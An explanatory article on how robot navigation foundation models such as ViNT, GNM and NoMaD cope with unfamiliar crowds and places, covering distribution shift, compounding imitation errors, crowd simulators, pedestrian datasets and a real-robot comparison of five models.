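# How robot navigation foundation models generalise to unfamiliar crowds and places

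## Navigation foundation models, training distributions and crowds

A navigation foundation model is trained on large, varied data so that it can steer robots in unfamiliar places, and often robots it wasn't trained on. Developers train it once, on recordings from many robots or on simulated drives, then deploy it with little or no further training. Its performance in an unfamiliar crowd depends a good deal on what the people in its training data were doing.

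A delivery robot's model might learn from ordinary pavement traffic, with a few people walking at a time, mostly at a steady pace and with gaps between them. If the robot then passes a stadium just as a match ends, it meets a crowd that fills the pavement and spills into the road. Some people walk arm in arm, some stop suddenly to wait for a friend, and hardly anyone looks down at the knee-high robot. The camera still works and the map is still correct, but the model learned to turn images into movements from scenes unlike this one, and its training recordings contain no example of the right movement here.

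### Policies and how robots learn them

That rule is a *policy*, a function π that takes the robot's observation o and goal g and returns an action a = π(o, g). The observation might be a camera image or a list of nearby people's positions. The goal might be a photograph of the destination or a pair of coordinates, and the action is usually a speed command or a short row of waypoints. A policy in this sense has a different role from a route planner. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) treats moving among pedestrians as local planning, which means reaching the next waypoint without hitting anyone. Global planning sets the waypoints and generally assumes that nothing moves.

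*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions of people or other controllers. Each training example pairs what the camera recorded with what the driver did next. The method is attractive because nobody has to define good driving, but the policy gets no examples of situations the driver avoided.

In *reinforcement learning*, the policy learns by trial and error, shifting towards actions that bring more rewards and fewer penalties. This usually happens in simulation, because trial and error among real people would be dangerous. For example, in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave their simulated robot 10 points for reaching its goal, 2 points for each metre of progress and minus 20 for a collision. A policy trained this way experiences its own mistakes, but only among the people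 the simulator provides. *HumAIN* (2026) notes that both kinds of learning spare engineers much of the hand-tuning that older rule-based methods need, but that the resulting policies can be brittle in edge cases.

### What "foundation" and "zero-shot" promise

*ViNT*, by Shah, Sridhar and colleagues, defines a robot foundation model as one that people can deploy zero-shot in new and useful settings and adapt to a task of their choice. *Zero-shot* means without further training in the new setting. Shah and colleagues also tried an hour of extra training on local driving data, which may help a great deal, but the result is no longer zero-shot.

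ViNT is a visual navigation model that takes recent camera images and a picture of the goal, and returns five waypoints and an estimate of how many time steps away the goal is. Its training data cover more than 100 hours of driving by eight kinds of robot. Because the waypoints scale with each robot's top speed, the same output works on slow and fast robots. The word "foundation" refers to this breadth more than to size, since ViNT has only 31 million parameters.

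*Embodied Navigation Foundation Model* (2025) later extended a single model across tasks as well as robots. *LightNav-0* (2026) reports runs of one unchanged model on humanoid, four-legged, flying and wheeled robots, with a separate program translating its trajectories into commands for each body, but it gives only qualitative results for those runs. Transfer between bodies looks uneven where it has been measured. In *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025), one model reached its goal in 99% of simulated runs on a wheeled robot and 40% on a humanoid, even in scenes labelled "empty".

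The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) credits such models with coping with unfamiliar surroundings, transferring from one robot to another, and understanding instructions. That list does not include how people move. Success in an unfamiliar building is therefore weak evidence about an unfamiliar crowd, though the omission doesn't show that the models fail among people. *Deploying Foundation Models for Embodied Navigation* (2026) identifies missing context as a basic limit of zero-shot use, because a model has trouble when the information it needs to act is absent from its inputs, its internal representation and its observation history. A crowd plausibly creates this problem all the time, since an image shows where a man is standing but may hold no clue about whether he will step aside.

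### Distribution shift

The *training distribution* consists of the situations a model met in training, each with its relative frequency. Write p_train(x) for the frequency of situation x in training and p_deploy(x) for its frequency where the robot ends up working. Here x covers the whole situation, including people's habits and reactions, and f(x) is the probability that the policy fails in it. The expected failure rates are then

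F_train = Σ p_train(x) f(x)  and  F_deploy = Σ p_deploy(x) f(x).

A *distribution shift* is any difference between p_train and p_deploy. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of open scenes and 30% of packed ones, and one in a thousand training scenes is packed. F_train is then about 1%. If the same policy is deployed where half the scenes are packed, F_deploy is 15.5%, even though its failure rate in each type of scene is unchanged. A test on held-back recordings from the original source would have missed the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes the related point that training and test data can both have few examples of the same situations.

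A situation is *out-of-distribution* when it is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that the field has no agreed definition, so how rare is a matter of choice. The paper adds that a model may do badly on rare inputs even without a distribution shift, because it had so few examples to learn from.

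Five kinds of shift matter for robots among people, and the stadium has an example of each.

Navigation foundation models aim most directly to handle differences in *place and appearance*. A robot may encounter floodlights instead of daylight, steel barriers instead of hedges, and flags that hide the outlines of bodies, while people may still walk as they did in the training data. Statisticians call it covariate shift when only the inputs change and the right response to each input stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images.

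*Pedestrian behaviour* shifts when people move differently from those in the training data, even if there are no more of them. For example, fans may run for the last train or walk in linked rows that don't let anyone through. Yao and colleagues tested policies under such changes, as did Li, Guo and Li (2026) more recently in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*. Both teams used small specialised policies, not foundation models.

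*Density* is the number of people per square metre. Mavrogiannis and colleagues found average densities between 0.31 and 0.40 in five widely used recordings of pedestrians, with no value above 0.75. At 0.35, each person has nearly three square metres. People outside the gates may have far less space, and a robot that relies on finding gaps can freeze there, meaning it stops because no movement looks safe.

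*People's response to the robot* can change even when nothing else does. Shoppers who pass it every morning step round it without thinking, but a supporter looking at his phone may walk into it, and a group of teenagers may block it for fun. Recordings made without a robot present don't show how people respond to one.

*Local custom or rules* decide which side people pass on, who gives way at a gate, and whether a robot may use a road that police have closed to cars. The same picture can therefore call for different actions in different places. If a man walks straight at the robot, moving right may be correct in one town and wrong in the next. This is close to what Sinha and colleagues call concept shift, a change in the process that generates the data. More pictures won't help unless the data also show which custom applies where.

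At the stadium all five occur together, so a failure there would not by itself reveal its cause. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and infer too much from a success. A model that drives well through a new city on a quiet morning has shown that it can handle a new place and appearance, and perhaps new customs, but it has not been tested on density.

### Why small errors grow

A policy trained by imitation can also cause a shift through its own errors. Suppose the robot drifts 20 centimetres to the left of the line a human driver would have taken. Its camera now records a view slightly unlike anything in the data, so its next action is slightly worse. A few seconds later the robot is heading into the oncoming stream of people, where no demonstrator ever drove. A closed-loop test can expose this problem because the robot's actions change what it sees next, whereas an open-loop test only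 compares predictions with recordings made along the demonstrator's path.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let ε be the probability, per step, that the policy picks a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits. Let a drive last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let J be the expected total cost. Then

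J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

Roughly, the policy has T chances to go wrong, each with probability ε, and one wrong turn can spoil up to T steps.

ViNT makes four decisions a second, so 100 decisions take 25 seconds. With ε = 0.001, it would make an average of 0.1 mistakes in that time if mistakes didn't affect later decisions. The bound allows an extra cost of up to 10. Over 50 seconds, the average rises to 0.2 and the bound to 40. The bound is only an upper limit, but Ross and colleagues cite a simple sequence-prediction problem in which the expected number of mistakes has an exact formula and grows in the same way. For ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200, nearly four times as many.

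The bound covers the worst case, in which the robot cannot recover from a single mistake. Since no step can cost more than 1, the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds 1/T. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost grows only in proportion to T if an expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps and if ε measures the policy's errors in the states it reaches by itself. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims to meet the second condition by letting the learner drive, having an expert label each state with the action he would have taken, and adding the labelled states to the training data. Recovery is easy in an empty square, but in a dense crowd a wrong step can put the robot in a gap that closes behind it, which is much closer to the worst case.

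Quadratic growth isn't inevitable even without such corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that with a logarithmic loss, the number of demonstrations needed can be independent of the length of the task. The result requires that the total reward of a run stays within a controlled range and that the class of policies is not too complex, and the paper focuses on the case where this class contains the expert's policy. But both this result and the older bound apply to a policy working in the environment where its demonstrations were recorded. If the crowd changes, the ε from the old recordings no longer describes the robot's error rate.

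### The people inside the simulator

When a policy is trained in simulation, the rules that move the simulated people are part of its training distribution. NAVER LABS Europe's *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation* explains that many developers train in simulation because varied scenes and real driving data are hard to obtain, and because simulated crashes cause no damage. Two rule-based pedestrian models recur in this research.

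In Helbing and Molnár's *social force model*, described in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, each walker accelerates as if several forces were acting at once. One force, equal to (v₀e − v)/τ, pulls the walker back towards a preferred velocity, where e is the desired direction, v₀ the desired speed, v the current velocity and τ a reaction time. In the simulations, v₀ averaged 1.34 metres per second and τ was half a second. Other forces push the walker away from people and walls and fade quickly with distance. People outside the walker's field of view have half the effect. Further terms can add attraction to friends or shop windows, and random variation. Simulated crowds walking in opposite directions on a walkway 10 metres wide formed about four lanes, although no walker had planned it.

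Walkers in this model cooperate automatically, without negotiating or reasoning about how others will respond. *Computer Simulations of Pedestrian Dynamics and Trail Formation* adds that the forces between two people need not be equal, so one may give way more than the other, and that each walker respects the others' private space. The basic equations favour neither left nor right, so a robot trained among such walkers would not learn a local rule about which side to pass on unless a programmer had added one.

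*Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance*, or ORCA, works with velocities instead of forces. Each agent uses its neighbours' motion to choose a velocity that should avoid a collision. The method is called "reciprocal" because each agent assumes the others will do part of the avoiding. When Yao and colleagues plotted the two models side by side, ORCA walkers turned more sharply and passed closer to one another. Crowd simulators in general, as Mavrogiannis and colleagues complain, have everyone obey the same law and know the state of every neighbour, although people leaving a stadium do neither.

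Researchers also choose whether the simulated people avoid the robot as well as each other. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018), which used ORCA for its simulated people, tested both options. People reacted only to each other when the robot was "invisible", but also made way for it when it was "visible", which the paper described as more realistic. Yao and colleagues later measured how this choice affects a policy, again a small specialised one. After training among people who made way for it, their robot collided in 0.93% of test runs with people who made way and 49.52% with people who ignored it. After training among people who ignored it, the rates were 0.08% and 2.93% respectively.

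## What pedestrian datasets record and what they miss

Recordings show how real people walk rather than how a simulator's rules make them walk, but a policy trained on recordings can learn only from encounters that somebody recorded and kept. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) finds that real-world datasets lack scale and varied social interactions, while synthetic ones are hard to make resemble real environments. Six datasets published between 2022 and 2026 show how particular kinds of crowd behaviour were left out.

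### Six datasets and how their makers collected them

For the *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) steered two robots around the University of Texas at Austin by joystick, with the operator walking about two metres behind. They recorded at peak hours and, on two game days, among the crowds near the university's football stadium. A model trained on SCAND may therefore have been exposed to something like a stadium crowd, but only in part of the dataset's 8.7 hours.

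*Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues, 2023) presents MuSoHu, a dataset recorded by people wearing a helmet of robot sensors instead of by a robot. The wearers walked through a university campus and the Washington DC area, often repeating a route at a casual, neutral and rushed pace. A helmet is much easier to take into a shopping centre than a robot, but a walker's head bobs and sits higher than most robots' sensors, and legs don't move like wheels. There were also no joystick commands to record, so the team had to work out each walker's speed and turning from successive positions.

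The newer datasets each address a gap in this early work. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025) recorded dense campus traffic to train a small specialised imitation policy, which is not a foundation model. *PeRoI* (Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues, 2025) filmed pedestrians from above to find out how people react to robots. *Bi3* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) put pairs of people in a small laboratory space with an autonomous robot to capture close encounters. *ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled recordings from eight teams in five countries.

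| Dataset | Hours | Sites | Robots | Collection method | Crowding reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAND, Karnan and colleagues | 8.7 | One campus in Austin | One four-legged, one wheeled | Joystick, operator close behind | 27 "large crowd" labels across 138 drives |
| MuSoHu, Nguyen and colleagues | About 20 | One campus and the Washington DC area | None | People walking in a sensor helmet | 45 "large crowd" labels across about 300 walks |
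| Ratatouille, Han and colleagues | 11 | One campus | One wheeled | Automatic path-following, with an expert taking over when necessary | Typically 5 to 30 people around the robot at peak times |
| PeRoI, Agrawal and colleagues | 142 by its own count | Two outdoor sites | Three types, one of which also moved | Fixed overhead camera | 18,669 walking tracks, no density figure |
| Bi3, Stratton and colleagues | 10.5 | Laboratories in Ann Arbor and Toulouse | One light, one heavy | Staged task, five autonomous controllers | Two people in 3.5 by 3.5 metres |
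| ACME, Marpally and colleagues | 29.35 on board, 43.5 overhead | Eight sites in five countries | Seven, including four-legged and suitcase robots | Remote driving, or a person holding the robot's handle | 352 "large crowd" labels across 3,013 segments |

PeRoI's length is uncertain, because Marpally and colleagues list it at 67.2 minutes, which differs from the other reported figure. The two figures may count different things, so the number of tracks is a safer guide to its size. ACME is the largest collection of human demonstrations in its own comparison. That comparison also lists 75 hours for HuRON, which a robot recorded indoors while driving itself.

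Crowding figures from different datasets can't be compared on one scale. A "large crowd" label in SCAND means that a crowd appeared at some point in a drive, and those drives average nearly four minutes, whereas ACME segments average 35 seconds. A single measure can also be misleading, because a robot has to cope with both the density of people and how close they come to each other. In Bi3, two people shared 12.25 square metres, a density of 0.16 people per square metre, which is about half what Mavrogiannis and colleagues found in older street recordings. Yet Stratton and colleagues report smaller minimum distances between people in Bi3 than in any dataset they compared it with, because each participant had to keep crossing the room to fetch blocks for a tower.

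### Comparing ACME with the older recordings

Marpally and colleagues measured crowding in the robot's camera images by counting the pedestrians a detector found in each image and calculating how much of the image those pedestrians covered. Coverage is a rough guide to closeness, since a nearby person fills more of the image. Two of their sample images have eight detected people each, but in one, more of the people are close to the robot, which makes that scene much harder to get through.

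SCAND has more images with many people in them, but ACME has a larger proportion of images with people close to the robot. SCAND also has the most open ground in view, so its robots may often have seen large crowds from a distance. MuSoHu has the least open ground, but mainly because the people recording it walked through narrow, empty passages. Scenes that combine tight space with nearby people are more common in ACME than in the other two.

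ACME also has far fewer images without people, partly because the teams filtered out data without pedestrians. Neither image measure gives people per square metre. Marpally and colleagues caution that such figures depend on the camera and on how well the detector works, and cameras on a helmet and a knee-high robot would presumably produce different values in the same crowd. Their overhead cameras do give distances in metres, and by that measure ACME looks less crowded. The average distance between the two closest people was larger than in all but one of the pedestrian datasets compared, although it also varied the most. SCAND and MuSoHu have no overhead tracks, so they weren't included in this comparison.

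The team then ran a conventional route planner on the recorded scenes, with a target point five metres ahead on the path the human had taken. The planner failed about twice as often per minute on ACME as on SCAND, which had the next highest rate. Most failures happened because a pedestrian was standing on the target point. The higher failure rate is good evidence that people were in the way more often, but it doesn't show that the encounters required more social judgement. The planner's paths differed from the human ones by similar amounts in all three datasets.

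Two visual navigation models, ViNT and NoMaD, also did worse on ACME than on SCAND. ViNT's predicted endpoint was on average 0.85 metres from the human's on ACME and 0.46 metres on SCAND, and NoMaD's errors were 1.44 and 0.79 metres. But both models had trained on SCAND, and both did about as badly on MuSoHu (0.83 and 1.53 metres), where many scenes are nearly empty. ACME's unfamiliarity therefore explains the gap at least as well as its denser crowds do. The comparison was open-loop, so it doesn't show whether a robot using either model would have hit anyone.

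Because ACME covers several countries, it adds evidence about local passing customs. Marpally and colleagues looked at every pair of moving pedestrians who came within four metres of each other and noted their relative positions when they were closest. In Germany and the United States, people overwhelmingly passed on the right. In Singapore and at the Japanese museum, they tended to pass on the left, but less consistently, and the habit was weaker still in narrow corridors. At the busiest sites, people followed one another in lanes, so far more close encounters were with someone in front or behind. A robot that had learned only "keep left in Japan" would not account for this shift in crowded places. The findings cover four countries because the Spanish team had no overhead camera. Germany and Singapore have one site each, so a difference between those two countries may be a difference between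 two campuses.

Operators behaved differently with different robots. Some ACME robots could play short spoken phrases, and the operator of a four-legged robot about 40 centimetres tall used "Attention, Robot Here" at a wider range of crowding levels than the operators of a robot 1.33 metres tall. The team suggests that people overlook the smaller robot. However, no site compared several robots, so the effect of a robot's shape can't be separated from the effects of the place and the operator.

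### Avoiding, ignoring or approaching the robot

PeRoI comes closest to measuring how a robot's presence affects pedestrians. Agrawal and colleagues filmed a path between office buildings and a campus plaza, and collected 15,461 walking tracks with no robot, 2,948 with a parked robot and only 260 with a moving one. People labelled each track recorded near a robot as avoidance if the pedestrian veered away, neutrality if they carried on, or attraction if they came closer.

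| Robot | Tracks | Approached | Avoided | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service robot, parked | 1,090 | 4.39% | 27.17% | 3.05 m |
| Industrial base, parked | 837 | 1.6% | 33.95% | 3.26 m |
| Four-legged robot, parked | 1,021 | 7.82% | 26.39% | 3.24 m |
| Four-legged robot, moving | 260 | 7.96% | 26.1% | 3.41 m |

In every row, about two thirds of people neither approached nor avoided the robot. The robot's appearance seems to matter, since the dog-like machine attracted almost five times the share of people that the industrial base did. The effect of movement is much less clear. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a moving robot repels people more strongly, but they base this on an average distance only 17 centimetres greater. The rates of approach and avoidance hardly changed, and the counts are small, since 7.96% of 260 tracks is about 21 people.

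The labels show the problem with assuming that everyone avoids a robot. When the team used the social force model to predict the PeRoI tracks, its average error was 1.118 metres. Adding a force that pushes pedestrians away from the robot reduced this only to 1.117 metres. A version with learned forces, which also allowed for groups and different reactions to the robot, had an average error of 0.744 metres. Some of that gain must come from the learning itself, because the same version also did better on the older ETH recordings, which contain no robot.

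### Causes that the papers document

The choice of *place and time* is the most obvious cause of these gaps. SCAND and the Ratatouille recordings were made on university campuses, as were parts of MuSoHu and PeRoI and the recordings at seven of ACME's eight sites. Recording at peak hours captures more people, but many of them are students who know the route. MuSoHu has 150 daytime labels and 40 for night. None of the six datasets includes a hospital or an evacuation, and SCAND's two game days are the closest they come to a mass event. Karnan and colleagues, who collected SCAND, warn that data from a single city may reflect regional habits, such as keeping to the right and overtaking on the left.

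Imbalance remains even when a team finds the crowds it was looking for. Han and colleagues collected their 11 hours over two weeks, prioritising the minutes between classes. They met people who deliberately blocked the robot, groups who walked alongside it, clusters of people talking and individuals looking at their phones. Yet in 73% of the demonstrations, the robot followed its existing path-following controller because the expert had no need to take over. If that share also holds for time, the dataset contains about three hours of other behaviour. *MUSON* (2025), which adds new labels to MuSoHu scenes, is also imbalanced, with mostly forward motion.

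An imbalance like this can teach a policy to ignore people. Training rewards a low average error, and a policy that uses only the path already gets most of the examples right. Han and colleagues countered this by giving the policy less capacity to represent the path than to represent people, along with several other changes to training. With the same training recordings, success in real-world trials with four to six people per scenario rose from 38% to 79% of episodes, and collisions fell from 0.06 to 0.01 per metre. So some apparent gaps in the data are failures to use it, at least for a small policy that receives people's positions directly.

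One of those changes, mirroring every scene, doubled the dataset and helped a great deal, but it also made passing on the left exactly as common as passing on the right. This presumably removes from the data any local custom about which side to pass on, which may be harmless on a campus path but unhelpful in a busy station.

All of MuSoHu and 83% of PeRoI's tracks were recorded without a robot present. This matters because roughly a third of the people PeRoI recorded near a robot reacted to it. A nearby operator can also affect how people react, and Nguyen and colleagues say it is unclear how reactions change when a person follows the robot, as in SCAND. ACME's remote operators were told to stay as far away as safety allowed, so that the robot would seem to be driving itself. But 10.4 of the dataset's 29.35 hours came from suitcase robots, whose operators held the handle, and at the two Japanese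 sites that used them, pedestrians responded mainly to the human. Stratton and colleagues say researchers can't learn from remote driving how people adapt to an autonomous robot's decisions, so they ran their own robots on five different controllers.

Editing removes some of the behaviour that cameras record. Agrawal and colleagues removed tracks faster than 2.7 metres per second to exclude running and cycling, and they removed people who lingered or walked in circles. These filters are sensible for a study of ordinary walking, but they would exclude someone sprinting for the last train or waiting for a friend. The team attributes PeRoI's narrow range of speeds to the site, though the filtering probably contributed too. ACME's operators similarly marked a segment for deletion if a pedestrian came up to them to talk.

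*Privacy and consent* limit what the datasets contain. PeRoI includes only positions and labels, with no identifiable images or precise demographic information. In ACME, about 83% of the on-board hours came from teams that blurred faces or masked whole bodies. Marpally and colleagues supply outlines and body keypoints as a substitute, which may preserve posture but not an expression or a quick glance. Bi3's survey data cover only 17 of the 34 participants in Michigan, where people could opt out of sharing their responses. Privacy rules may also keep researchers out of places such as schools and hospital wards, but that is an inference, and none of these papers describes a site that refused.

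The labels describe what happened but seldom why. SCAND's twelve labels include "overtaking" and "street crossing", and MuSoHu's casual, neutral and rushed labels describe the person wearing the helmet, not the people around her. Han and colleagues point out that their expert could infer intentions from subtle body cues, while the robot recorded only where people were. If the expert slows down because a woman has just glanced at an arriving bus, the data show the robot slowing for no visible reason. A policy can't learn the expert's rule from that example, however many copies it is trained on.

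Bi3 shows that records of movement can miss how people perceive a robot. Three of its controllers moved the robot with only subtle differences in speed, smoothness and distance, yet participants had very different impressions of them. In Toulouse, they rated one of the three 3.25 for "dangerous" on a nine-point scale and another 1.85. A model trained only on the paths would learn little about which controller people found safer.

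### Causes that remain inferences

Operators probably avoid dangerous situations, and so never record what happens in them. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly strong. Han and colleagues describe experts' ability to demonstrate complex scenes without collisions as an advantage of imitation learning, and Karnan and colleagues set out to record considerate driving. A careful operator who sees a crowd surging towards a gate will probably wait at the edge, so the dataset will contain an example of waiting but none of being caught in the middle. The papers don't report how often operators declined to enter a situation, so the size of this gap is unknown.

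Researchers can partly avoid this problem by working in a laboratory. One of Bi3's five controllers didn't perceive people, which produced examples of how people respond when a robot makes mistakes. The team limited its robots to 0.3 metres per second and had two consenting adults in the room, but nobody could responsibly repeat the experiment in a packed street.

The datasets' labels only partly document which events are rare. Even some everyday events have few labels. SCAND has six for blind corners and six for crossing a queue, and MuSoHu has five for waiting in line. Karnan and colleagues acknowledge that unusual interactions may be less frequent in their data. Much rarer events, such as a fall in a dense crowd or a sudden rush away from a blocked exit, are probably missing altogether, but the absence of labels can't prove this because most of the label lists have no entry for such events.

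### How many hours a rare event needs

A simple calculation shows how easily a dataset can miss an event altogether. Suppose that sudden rushes of this kind happen on average once in every 200 hours of recording, each independently of the last. The number of rushes in T hours then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of recording none is

P(none in T hours) = e^(−T/200).

SCAND, MuSoHu, Ratatouille, Bi3 and ACME's on-board recordings add up to about 80 hours. If an example occurs on average once every 200 hours, the probability that all five together contain none is e^(−80/200), or about 67%. A team would need about 600 hours (200 × ln 20) to have a 95% chance of recording at least one.

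The rate of one in 200 is only an illustration, and the assumption that every hour is equally likely to contain a rush is optimistic. Rushes happen at stadium gates and station platforms, so 80 hours of recording elsewhere could have almost no chance of including one. Internet video and recordings from FrodoBots pavement robots, which developers filter before training, offer many more hours, but the extra footage helps only if it comes from places where rushes happen.

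Even if the 600 hours do contain a rush, a policy can learn very little from a single event. A ten-second rush would make up one part in 216,000 of the recording, so a policy could get it completely wrong and its average error would hardly change. At ViNT's four decisions a second, those ten seconds would yield 40 training examples, but they would all show the same people at the same gate in the same light. These examples don't show whether the right response depended on the running people or on the red barrier beside them. Repeating the clip thousands of times during training would give it more weight but wouldn't resolve this ambiguity, because the barrier appears in every copy.

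A single clip also shows only one way to respond. Karnan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of two people was driving a robot along the same campus road. From ten-second clips, it was right 74.48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The drivers' styles differed, but the researchers regarded both as considerate. One clip also doesn't show how to recover from the small errors that grow in imitation learning. A developer who trains a policy on their only example has none left to test what it learned. At one rush per 200 hours, collecting 100 would take about 20,000 hours on average.

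## Five visual navigation models tested on real robots

Anyone can download a family of visual navigation models trained on SCAND and other recordings. In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) ran five of them, GNM, ViNT, NoMaD, NaviBridger and CrossFormer, on two robots in five places without extra training. None of the routes tested moving among pedestrians, so the study is mainly about unfamiliar places, appearances and robot bodies. It is still relevant to crowds, because a robot that hits desks or stops at the wrong door is unlikely to do better with people in the way.

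### Pictures in, waypoints out

Before a test, someone drives the robot along the route by hand and stores camera images at regular intervals. These images, in order, are the map, and the last one shows the destination. The map contains no coordinates or outline of the walls.

During a run, each model uses recent camera images and a picture from the chain to produce one or more waypoints, much as ViNT does. A separate controller turns these into motor commands. GNM, for example, uses the current image and five earlier ones, and shrinks every picture to 85 by 64 pixels. At that resolution, a distant person covers only a few pixels.

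The system also uses the distance estimate, measured in time steps, to locate the robot. It picks the stored picture that seems closest, treats it as the robot's position in the chain and steers towards the next one. When the robot appears to have reached the last picture, the system counts the goal as found. A bad distance estimate can therefore end a run in the wrong place even if the steering is good.

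### What each design changed

The main contribution of *GNM* (Shah, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) was a way to pool data from very different robots. It combined recordings from six robots, with top speeds from a slow walk to 10 metres per second, and introduced the scaling of waypoints by top speed that ViNT later adopted. In moderately difficult indoor places, the robot covered on average 95% of the way to its goal with scaled waypoints, compared with 26% without scaling. The paper's table lists 70 hours of driving, of which 41 are off-road and only the 9 hours from SCAND are on pavements.

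ViNT replaced GNM's simple final layers with a Transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. Shah and colleagues also found that a network given the goal picture separately often failed to use it, so they stacked the goal picture on the current image to let the network learn from the difference between the two.

Sridhar, Shah and colleagues (2023) hid the goal picture in half of the training examples for *NoMaD*, so the model can head for a known goal or explore without one. It generates waypoints by diffusion, refining random noise step by step.

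NaviBridger starts that process from a rough first guess instead of noise. *Prior Does Matter* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a small learned network to produce the guess. In a simulated building with obstacles that were missing from the map, a robot that followed only the first guess succeeded in 20% of runs, and refining the guess raised this to 88%.

CrossFormer, which Doshi, Walke and colleagues (2024) presented in *Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning*, controls robot arms as well as wheeled, legged and flying robots. It has separate output stages for different kinds of robot and doesn't convert their actions to a common scale. In the Guerrier study, ViNT supplied CrossFormer's distance estimates, so its errors in recognising a goal come partly from ViNT.

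### When demonstrators disagree about which side to pass

GNM learns by minimising the squared difference between its waypoints and those the driver followed. This works badly when drivers make different but equally good choices. Suppose a woman is standing in the middle of a corridor and the goal is directly behind her. Half the demonstrators pass 0.6 metres to her left and half pass 0.6 metres to her right. If y is the sideways position of the predicted waypoint, with left as positive, the average squared error is

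L(y) = ½(y − 0.6)² + ½(y + 0.6)² = y² + 0.36.

The error is smallest at y = 0, which sends the robot straight at her. Either correct answer has an error of 0.72, twice as much. No demonstrator drove down the middle, but more recordings of the same behaviour would lead to the same wrong answer. Even if 70% of demonstrators pass on the left, the prediction with the smallest error is only 0.24 metres to the left, which is probably still too close to miss her.

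A goal off to one side can break the tie, as can earlier images showing that the robot has already begun to turn. Averaging is therefore most dangerous before the robot starts turning, when a person is straight ahead and nothing in the images favours either side.

A diffusion model handles this by learning a different task. During training, the developer takes a recorded set of waypoints, adds random noise and has the network predict the noise. To produce an action, the model starts from random waypoints a^K and repeats a correction K times. In NoMaD, K is 10 and each step is

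a^(k−1) = α(a^k − γ ε(c, a^k, k) + noise),

where c summarises the camera images and the goal, ε is the network's estimate of the noise, and α and γ set the size of the correction.

Training still uses squared error, but the network now takes the noisy waypoint as input along with the scene. Suppose the waypoint is 0.2 metres to the woman's left and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The waypoint is about 14 times as likely to have started as a left-hand example as a right-hand one, so the best estimate of the original is 0.52 metres to the left. The network is still averaging, but the left-hand examples get almost all the weight. A random start slightly to one side therefore tends to finish on that side.

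*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) showed this with a robot arm that had to push a T-shaped block and could go round the block either way. The model learned both routes and kept to one in each run, while an earlier method failed to commit to either. It stayed consistent partly by predicting a sequence of actions and carrying out several before predicting again. A robot facing a pedestrian would presumably need the same consistency, because a person can't easily step aside for a robot that keeps changing direction.

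Sridhar and colleagues tested the idea on a real robot in unfamiliar places. When the robot had to explore to find its goal, NoMaD succeeded in 98% of runs, with an average of 0.2 collisions. A version of ViNT that, like NoMaD, had its goal picture hidden in training, but predicted a single answer, succeeded in 50%, with an average of 1.0 collisions. When the robot had a goal picture to follow, NoMaD succeeded in 90% of runs and that version of ViNT in only 30%. But hiding the goal picture in training may have weakened ViNT here, since the ordinary ViNT policy, which also predicts a single answer, matched NoMaD at 92% in a separate comparison. That result fits the averaging account, because a goal picture often settles which way to go.

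Diffusion doesn't help a model choose the better side to pass on. If 70% of the training examples show passing on the right, an ideal diffusion model will pass on the left about 30% of the time, even in a town where everyone keeps right. It also can't generate a sensible manoeuvre unlike anything in its training data.

### The five routes

Guerrier and colleagues used a tracked robot called Bunker and a four-legged one called Spot. They recorded each route by hand and then had the models repeat it.

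| Place | Robot | Route length | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Bunker | 3.7 m | Straight run towards a cardboard box |
| Office loop | Bunker | 28.0 m | Desks, chairs and a full circuit |
| Arena | Spot | 20.1 m | Leave by one door, enter the third on the left |
| Stairs | Spot | 6.2 m | Two identical-looking staircases |
| Snow | Bunker | 19.0 m | Snow-covered car park |

Bunker had no built-in collision prevention, and its runs ended at the first collision. Spot's built-in controller prevents collisions, so its two routes test only whether the model finds the way. Each model made three runs in most places, ten in the office and up to five in the arena. The team tried CrossFormer only in the corridor and the arena.

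| Model | Collisions, corridor | Collisions, office loop | Goal signalled, arena | Distance from goal, arena | Distance from goal, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0/3 | 5/10 | 2/3 | 0.91 m | 1.12 m |
| ViNT | 0/3 | 1/10 | 2/5 | 3.09 m | 9.96 m |
| NoMaD | 3/3 | 2/10 | 5/5 | 7.97 m | 10.76 m |
| NaviBridger | 2/3 | 9/10 | 3/5 | 11.23 m | 4.78 m |
| CrossFormer | 3/3 | Not tested | 5/5 | 10.56 m | Not tested |

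"Goal signalled" means that the model's output placed the robot at the goal, whether or not the robot was there. The distances are averages over each model's runs.

### Collisions with furniture and walls

The two older models got through the corridor without a collision, but the three newer ones mostly didn't. Guerrier and colleagues conclude that even sophisticated designs have little geometric understanding, meaning they can't reliably locate obstacles from images.

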